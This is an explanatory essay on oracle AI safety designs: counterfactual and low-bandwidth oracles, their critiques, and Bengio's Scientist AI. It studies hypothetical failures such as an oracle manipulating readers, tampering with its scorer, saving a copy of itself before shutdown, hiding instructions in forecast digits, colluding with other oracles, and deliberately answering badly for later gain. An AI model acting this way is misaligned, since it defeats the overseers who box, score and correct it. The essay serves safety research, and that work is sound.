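Bengio's group at the nonprofit LawZero has tried another approach in developing the Scientist AI. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) cite the 2017 paper as a source for training a predictor only on counterfactual questions. They ask how likely an event would be if the predictor gave a particular answer, and repeat the question for different answers. This covers the world in which people do read the answer, but they say that evaluating such questions accurately is still an open problem. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested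 AI Predictor* describes training on a fixed dataset, with no feedback from the effects of published answers. Erasures would then not be needed to keep those effects out of the reward.

### The low-bandwidth oracle

The other 2017 design lets people read every answer. Alice writes a list of acceptable answers, and the oracle picks one. A choice from a thousand options conveys at most about 10 bits, little more than a single typed character, so the oracle can't spell out a persuasive argument. It still has a motive to influence people, but few means of doing so.

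Alice has to guess how short to make the list. Armstrong notes that a tiny message might be enough if the box is easy to hack, while an oracle that had to convince a large group of sceptics, each with a veto, might need a huge one. The reward must again be episodic, or the oracle could spread a long message over many answers. Alice can still split a big question into small ones if she checks and rewards each answer before asking for the next. For example, an oracle could guide her through a series of doors if a sign behind each correct door confirmed the choice.

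Because people see the answer, Alice can base the reward on her own judgement of how things turned out. She doesn't even have to define success in advance if the oracle can predict what she will approve of. But the oracle can now earn reward by changing the outcome. Armstrong therefore recommends questions that are "top-answer-preserving". Let $R(o)$ be the reward for answer $o$, and let $\varnothing$ mean that the oracle gives no answer. The condition is

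$$\arg\max_{o} E(R(o)\mid\varnothing)=\arg\max_{o} E(R(o)\mid o)$$

Under this condition, the option that would have been best without an answer is also the best one to name. Forecasts can still affect the world, as long as they don't change which option is best.

A second experiment with the alphabet companies breaks the condition. The oracle sees 14 of them and has to name the most profitable. Naming a company in an even position (A, C, E and so on, counting A as 0) raises its profit by 10, and naming any other company lowers its profit by 10. Suppose the best two companies on the list are B, with an average profit of 22, and C, with 21. Naming B lowers B's profit to 12 and makes the answer wrong, while naming C raises C's profit to 31 and makes the answer right. The network learned this game less accurately than the version without reactions. More importantly, Alice may learn nothing from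 a correct answer about which company was best before the oracle spoke.

### Four oracles on one problem

In 2019 Armstrong compared both designs with two less cautious oracles in a simulation. Each oracle predicts a number $x$ between −5 and 5, and the prediction affects both the average outcome and how much the outcome varies. Two predictions, −2 and 4, equal the average outcome they produce. The outcome varies much more at 4, so the expected squared error there is 16, compared with 1 at −2. Armstrong also added a tiny region around 2.5 with no error at all, to represent cheating by hacking the set-up or tricking a person.

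| Oracle | How it chooses | Where it ends up | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deluded | Averages past outcomes, ignoring its own influence | 4 in 69.3% of runs, −5 in the rest | 16 or 9 |
| Low-bandwidth | Tries 11 whole numbers, then keeps the best | −2 in 50.3% of runs, −3 in the rest | 1 |
| High-bandwidth | Does the same with 101 numbers, 0.1 apart | 2.5, the cheat | 0 |
| Counterfactual | Averages outcomes from erasures only | 1 | 1 if unread, 2 if read |

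The deluded oracle did badly because its predictions kept changing the data it learned from. The low-bandwidth oracle avoided the cheat only because the dangerous answer, 2.5, isn't a whole number and so wasn't on its list. Armstrong knew what the dangerous answer was when he built the simulation, but Alice would have to keep such answers off her list without knowing what they look like. This oracle was also about as likely to settle on −3, which always produces −4, as on the honest prediction of −2, which is right on average, because both have an expected squared error of 1.

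One time in ten, an erasure sends the world a 0 instead of the counterfactual oracle's prediction. The average outcome after an erasure is 1, and the oracle soon learns to predict 1. Armstrong gives its loss as $(x-1)^2$, which falls to zero, but this omits the outcome's constant variance of 1. The full expected squared error is $(x-1)^2+1$, which is 1 even for a perfect prediction. If people read the prediction of 1, the average outcome rises to 2 and the expected squared error is 2.

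### What people could usefully ask

*Contest* illustrates each design with a funder who must choose among a million AI safety projects. With a low-bandwidth oracle, the funder supports the team the oracle picks and another chosen at random, then rewards the oracle if its team does better over the next year. The random team is necessary because the funder acts on the answer, which leaves no unaffected world for comparison. This version has no erasures. With a counterfactual oracle, the funder promises that after an erasure it will fund two random teams for a year and compare them. The oracle is then asked which team would most consistently beat a random rival. With a million candidates, though, a random pair will almost never include the oracle's choice, so direct checks on that choice would be extremely rare.

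Armstrong announced the winners in June 2020, in *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!*. He thought the best ideas for the counterfactual oracle had it report what people would have achieved by doing some difficult work themselves. Wei Dai won that category with several suggestions. One was to have the oracle predict the best posts on the AI Alignment Forum over some future period. After an erasure, the forum's members keep writing without the oracle's help, and a program later compares its predictions with the posts that readers rated highest. Usually there is no erasure, and people get the research early.

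The difference between our world and the one where the answer goes unread does little harm here. A stock price forecast loses its value if publishing it moves the price, but a sound argument is still sound even if nobody ends up writing it. Wei Dai also suggested having the oracle predict newspapers to give early warning of disasters. After an erasure, people would wait for the real newspapers. He pointed out that the oracle couldn't predict a disaster severe enough to disable it or its scorer, so the predicted news might be falsely reassuring.

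William_S shared the low-bandwidth prize for a way to use an oracle to criticise plans. People list possible objections to a plan for building a safe AI, and the oracle picks the one most worth thinking about. They spend equal time on that objection and a random one, then reward the oracle if its choice proved more useful. The method doesn't use erasure, but people's judgements could be biased if they know which objection the oracle chose. Another contestant, who proposed having an oracle rank experiments, suggested hiding its ranking until independent experts had assessed the results.

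Wei Dai shared this prize for proposing that an oracle help find evidence of serious crimes. The oracle names a location on Earth and somewhere to look there, such as a basement, and investigators search it. If locations are accurate to ten metres, the oracle has trillions of options, but each choice conveys only about as much information as five or six typed characters.

The counterfactual uses can require more of people. In one entry, people promise that a week after an erasure they will write the most useful message they can to their past selves, and the oracle has to predict that message. If they would break the promise, an accurate oracle will predict that they write nothing. Armstrong's example of a price forecast requires the programmers not to ask any oracle the same question for a month. The contestant who proposed the weekly message suggested that operators who sell an oracle's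 answers could buy "erasure insurance" to compensate clients when an answer is erased.

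## Do these oracles stay safe when training is imperfect and other AIs exist?

In arguing for his two designs, Armstrong assumes that the oracle stays in its box, the automatic scorer works, training produces an oracle that pursues its reward, and no other AI interferes. Critics have questioned all four assumptions.

### The scorer and the shutdown

Alex Turner, a safety researcher, objected in 2019 that although the counterfactual oracle spares people from having to resist its arguments during an erasure, it requires them to build a scorer and a box that a superintelligence cannot subvert. If the question is about a share price, the oracle might score best by tampering with the machine that tracks the price. People would struggle to notice, because they have promised not to look at the answer. The shutdown has a similar weakness. The oracle needs time to think before it answers, and Turner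 asked what would stop it from using that time to preserve a copy of itself.

Wei Dai replied in his 2019 post *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* that the scorer can be very simple. It stores the oracle's answer, waits for a true value that nobody could have adjusted to fit the answer, and computes the distance between the two, so the oracle can't get a better score through persuasion. Dai later added a note saying that he had changed his mind. However simple its arithmetic, the scorer is a physical machine in the same world as the oracle.

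Suppose the oracle forecasts a profit of 6 and the company is heading for 8. The oracle could reduce its error by forecasting 8, by making the scorer register a perfect match, or by getting out of the box and pushing the company's profit down to 6. Dai first hoped to train a model to minimise the real distance between forecast and profit instead of the error the scorer reports. He then realised that such a model would still have an incentive to interfere with the company. To avoid this, it would also have to act as if it had no influence on the profit, which he called "a rather unnatural kind of agent".

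In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, another version of their paper, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) explicitly assume a perfect box and a scorer that the oracle can't manipulate. Turner's objection therefore doesn't refute their result, but it shows how much engineers would have to do to meet those assumptions. Dai's reply reduces that work, since a subtraction is easier to protect than a human mind, but it also restricts the questions people can ask. Dai's winning entry in *Contest*, which has the oracle predict a forum's best posts, needs a program that judges how similar two texts are. Dai acknowledged that the oracle might write text that attacks this program, which could force people to use a cruder measure.

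### Learning from erasures

Dai's post describes the counterfactual oracle as a form of supervised learning, in which a model produces an output and training moves that output closer to a known correct answer, called the label. He adds that the oracle's output must not affect the label, that learning must continue for as long as people use the oracle, and that training episodes must be chosen at random. In these terms, an erasure is the selection of an episode for training.

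In *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, Paul Christiano explains why random selection helps. Developers normally collect labelled data, train a model and then deploy it. The model may then fail because the world has changed or because it learned a pattern that holds only in the training data. Christiano suggests letting the system answer first and only then deciding at random whether to label the case. The system can't tell which cases will count, so if it does well on those, it should do equally well on the rest. The random choices must be unpredictable to the system, because an oracle that foresaw the erasures could be accurate in those episodes and manipulative in all the others.

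The guarantee is also statistical. If erasures happen 1% of the time and an oracle starts giving dangerous answers, there is a 99% chance that someone will read the first one.

Michaël Trazzi, another researcher, worried that such an oracle would learn too slowly. At a 1% erasure rate, collecting 1,000 labels takes about 100,000 episodes, and for much of that time people would be reading answers from a barely trained oracle. He feared that it might hit on an escape message while trying outputs at random. Another commenter thought the chance of this was infinitesimal, which seems right for any message long enough to contain a real argument. Dai suggested training the oracle on other data first and using erasures to keep it up to date.

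Trazzi also objected to the zero rewards. Under squared error, a perfect forecast earns 0, and so does every forecast that people read, however bad. A forecast that is off by 3 earns −9 in an erasure and 0 otherwise, for an average of −0.09. The honest answer still has the highest expected reward, but a learner has to find it when most of its rewards are zeros that don't reflect accuracy. Dai proposed skipping the unscored episodes so that they don't change the oracle, and Trazzi agreed that this would work. Armstrong's experiment with the alphabet companies already skipped them.

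### What does training produce?

Dai listed several problems that a secure scorer and plenty of data would not solve. An oracle that can't predict people exactly might approximate them with something human-like that has different values. An oracle that foresaw a hostile government or AI seizing the scorer might give answers that serve that government or AI. An oracle might also conclude that it is probably in a simulation whose operators will eventually alter the scores.

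The most general problem on Armstrong's list is inner alignment, the question of whether a trained model pursues the objective it was trained on or another that fitted the training equally well. Armstrong needs a short-sighted oracle, which minimizes only its error on the current question. Training might instead produce a far-sighted one, which minimizes its total error over all the questions it will ever get. As long as the far-sighted oracle can't influence later questions, it gives the same answers as the short-sighted one, so the two can't be distinguished by their scores. If it can influence later questions, it might answer badly now to get easier ones later.

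Dai doubted that training would produce a far-sighted oracle. Gradient descent, the standard training method, repeatedly adjusts a model to reduce its current error, whereas a far-sighted oracle sometimes accepts a larger error now. Evan Hubinger, another safety researcher, thought that far-sighted models might be simpler or easier to find, because the boundary between episodes is artificial.

Another commenter described a training method that would favour far-sightedness by completely scrambling the model after every failed episode and leaving it alone after every success. The method only checks the current episode, but a model that arranges its own future successes will survive longest. Most common methods instead roughly optimise one episode at a time. This removes one source of far-sighted oracles, but we still don't know whether training will produce a far-sighted oracle or one that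 cares only about the current episode when both score equally well.

In the discussion under *Contest*, Christiano objected to the argument that a reward-seeking model won't manipulate because manipulation doesn't earn reward. He wanted people to show that training will actually find a model with the desired property. Armstrong's proof that honest answers earn the most reward is the kind of argument Christiano rejected. It describes how an oracle would behave if it pursued exactly this reward, but doesn't show that training would produce such an oracle.

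Christiano also doubted that erasures were necessary. Developers usually pick the model that best predicts data they have already gathered, so a candidate model can't improve its score by influencing those data. He accepted that repeated training can still settle on a self-confirming prediction, but asked why that would be bad. The bank example suggests an answer. An oracle that learns from bank runs caused by its own mistaken forecasts will keep predicting runs, and sound banks will fail. Erasures would help here even if no oracle tried to manipulate anyone.

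### Several oracles at once

Limits that are safe for one oracle may not be safe for two. In an example from Armstrong and O'Rourke, people trust messages of up to 5 bits (32 options), but their question has 1,024 possible answers. They could ask one low-bandwidth oracle for the first 5 bits and another for the last 5. This is fine if they can check the first half of the answer, reward the first oracle and shut it down before starting the second. But if they can check only the complete answer, both rewards depend on the combined message, and the oracles can collude on a 10-bit message that nobody has judged safe.

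Counterfactual oracles can spoil each other's forecasts without colluding, so Armstrong and O'Rourke forbid asking the same question again after an erasure. Rubi Hudson and Johannes Treutlein, in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, expect operators to repeat the question anyway, perhaps in different words. They add that answers to related questions can reveal what an erasure was meant to hide.

One operator also can't stop others from running their own oracles. Suppose Alice and Bob each have a counterfactual oracle, and both oracles forecast the profit of the same company. As in Armstrong's experiment, the company earns 6 if nobody sees a forecast and 4.2 plus 60% of any forecast that people see. When an erasure hides Alice's forecast, people almost always still see Bob's. Her oracle therefore does best to report 4.2 plus 60% of Bob's forecast, and his does best to report 4.2 plus 60% of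 hers. If we ignore the rare double erasures, the only pair of forecasts that satisfies both conditions is 10.5 and 10.5. This is the self-confirming prediction, which a lone counterfactual oracle has no incentive to give.

For the bank, 5% and 99% would both be stable again. A single random event that hid both answers would solve the problem, but only if every owner of an influential oracle took part.

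### Messages from a future AI

One contestant had proposed that people write a message to their past selves a week after an erasure, and have the oracle predict it in advance. The same contestant warned that a hostile AI could take over during that week and write the message itself. An honest oracle would predict that text accurately, and people in the ordinary world, where no erasure happened, would read it. If people kept using oracles after the erasure, each forecast could pass on a message from a later one, so a hostile AI decades in the future could influence the present.

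Armstrong extended this "bucket chain" to oracles that only forecast numbers. Suppose an oracle forecasts a price two days ahead, and a hostile AI takes over after one day. The AI can make the price match the forecast. In return, the oracle uses the last few digits of its forecast to hide instructions that lead people to build a hostile AI sooner.

This requires a hostile AI to appear in the world where the answers stay hidden, and to gain enough power before the forecast period ends. Armstrong concluded that the chain could make such an AI appear sooner but not create one from nothing. Dai pointed out that the AI must also accept a loss in its own world, where an erasure happened, to benefit a version of itself in a world where none did. Decision theorists call this problem counterfactual mugging, and they disagree about whether a rational agent should accept the loss.

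The contestant eventually accepted a simple precaution, which is to stop using oracles for $N$ days whenever an oracle that forecasts $N$ days ahead has an erasure. The world where the answer is hidden then contains no further forecasts to pass a message along. An AI could still send a message back once, by up to $N$ days, so short forecasts are safer. Armstrong noted that a single date that no forecast crosses would also break the chain of forecasts. These precautions all need wide cooperation, and people would be tempted to cheat because longer forecasts are more valuable.

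Low-bandwidth oracles have a milder version of the problem. Suppose people ask an oracle to choose from several plans, one of which would stop a hostile AI that would otherwise give the oracle its maximum reward. The oracle then has a reason to recommend a different plan.

### Cooperation without communication

Armstrong later argued that oracles could bring about a hostile AI by themselves. Suppose Alice's and Bob's oracles never communicate, but each hides in its answer the design of an AI that would reward the other. When the answer from Alice's oracle is erased, people usually still read the one from Bob's. They build the AI it describes, which gives Alice's oracle its maximum reward. Hiding a design makes the forecast slightly less accurate, but this lowers the reward for Alice's oracle only when both answers are erased. At a 1% erasure rate, that happens in one in a hundred of the episodes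 in which it can receive a reward.

The oracles could make this deal if each understood how the other reasons. Under functional decision theory, an agent chooses as if it were also deciding for everyone who reasons the same way, so two oracles that follow it might both cooperate. Under causal decision theory, an agent considers only what its own choice causes, and two such oracles would not make the deal. But if Bob's oracle is committed to the deal and Alice's oracle knows it, the AI that people build from Bob's answer will reward Alice's oracle only for keeping its side. Alice's oracle then does best by cooperating, even under causal decision theory.

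Armstrong's attempted repair combines the two theories. Alice's oracle first assumes that it, and anything that reasons like it or predicts it, will give a fixed default answer. It works out how Bob's oracle would respond, then picks its own best answer to that response, as if its choice had no further connection with Bob's oracle. The default answer offers Bob's oracle nothing, so it has no reason to hide a design, and honesty is then best for both.

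Armstrong acknowledged weaknesses in the repair. Bob's oracle might pretend that it will hide a design whatever happens, and Alice's would have to see through the bluff. An oracle that reasons this way also loses out on useful deals, so it would prefer to build a successor that doesn't reason this way. And the repair doesn't stop low-bandwidth oracles from cooperating when they answer in turn. Each can see the earlier fragments of a dangerous message and gains by adding the next one, so ordinary causal reasoning is enough for them to cooperate. Armstrong thought they could be safe if they reasoned causally and answered simultaneously.

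The scenario depends on strong assumptions. The oracles must predict each other's reasoning in detail, people must build an AI from text hidden in a forecast, and that AI must gain power and reward the oracles before the episode ends. Hiding a design also does not by itself raise an oracle's score, so training does not directly encourage it unless another oracle is already committed to the deal. But Hudson and Treutlein point out that an oracle inclined to cooperate could behave exactly like a causal one throughout training, so the risk again depends on inner alignment.

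### Other hypothetical worlds

Hudson and Treutlein also asked whether an oracle could predict another hypothetical world with fewer of these problems. One option is a world where the oracle doesn't exist, but people there would still want an answer, so they might build another oracle. A world where nobody can build an oracle would avoid this, but it might be too different from ours to tell us much about, say, AI policy. Developers also couldn't train an oracle to predict it, because no real episode takes place in such a world.

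They suggest a compromise in which people receive the output of a much simpler oracle with fixed probabilities. This keeps the hypothetical world closer to ours, though several such oracles could still influence one another. Their overall conclusion is discouraging, because the hypothetical worlds that developers know how to train for are less safe than some that they don't know how to train for.

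### Scientist AI and consequence invariance

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues describe a different approach, the Scientist AI. Armstrong's oracle learns from new outcomes that its answer couldn't affect, while the Scientist AI's predictor learns only from a fixed dataset. Its target is the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that follow from a set of starting beliefs and the data.

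The paper calls the key requirement consequence invariance. Imagine relabelling possible futures without changing the past or any of the starting probabilities, for instance by swapping heads and tails in every future toss of a fair coin. A predictor $Q$ is consequence-invariant if, for every such relabelling $\sigma$,

$$Q(y\mid x)=Q(\sigma y\mid\sigma x)$$

where $Q(y\mid x)$ is the probability it gives to $y$ when $x$ is true. The authors prove that the Bayesian posterior has this property. They require the training process to treat relabelled predictors alike too, so that it can't favour one merely for bringing about heads.

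The protection depends on the symmetry. In one of the paper's examples, predictions influence whether a number moves up or down, and the symmetry swaps positive and negative. An invariant predictor can't steer the number towards +5 from both sides, because it would have to pull equally towards −5. It could still steer the number towards 0, because the swap leaves 0 unchanged.

The main theorem concerns predictors that are still imperfect. It calls a predictor dangerous if using it behind a safety filter would raise the risk of a specified harm above a chosen limit. At every training step,

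$$P(\text{dangerous predictor})\leq C\times R$$

When possible predictors are grouped by training error, $R$ is the highest share of dangerous ones in any group before training. $C$ is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share within a group. If $R$ is one in a billion and $C$ is 1,000, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million. If $C$ is a billion instead, the bound rises to 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing.

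The proof is short, and the theorem's usefulness depends almost entirely on whether $C$ and $R$ are small. The authors argue that $R$ is small because serious harm needs many coordinated errors. In their example, a predictor that vets a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 crucial replies for each of 100 users to cause serious harm. If each error had an independent 1% chance, the probability of making them all would be $10^{-20{,}000}$. The authors stress that this is only an illustration and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. A single hidden goal could produce all the errors together, which is the inner alignment worry.

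They argue that $C$ is small because nothing in the training signal points towards dangerous predictors. This answers Christiano's demand better than the oracle papers do, since it at least addresses what training selects. But nobody can yet calculate either number. They also say that experiments could refute a claim that $R$ is small but not certify it.

The theorem covers a single predictor, so it doesn't rule out the interactions between oracles described above. It also doesn't cover deliberate misuse or agents that people build around the predictor. In an interview that Rob Wiblin recorded in April 2026, Bengio explained that people can ask an honest predictor how likely an action is to achieve a user's goal while meeting a safety goal. A program that asks this about many actions and carries out the best one is an agent, even if the predictor has no goals.

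Bengio sees this as a way to build useful agents, and said he was extending the mathematics to give them similar guarantees. But a program choosing among thousands of actions will tend to pick those whose safety the predictor has overestimated. Bengio acknowledged that someone could remove the safety filter.
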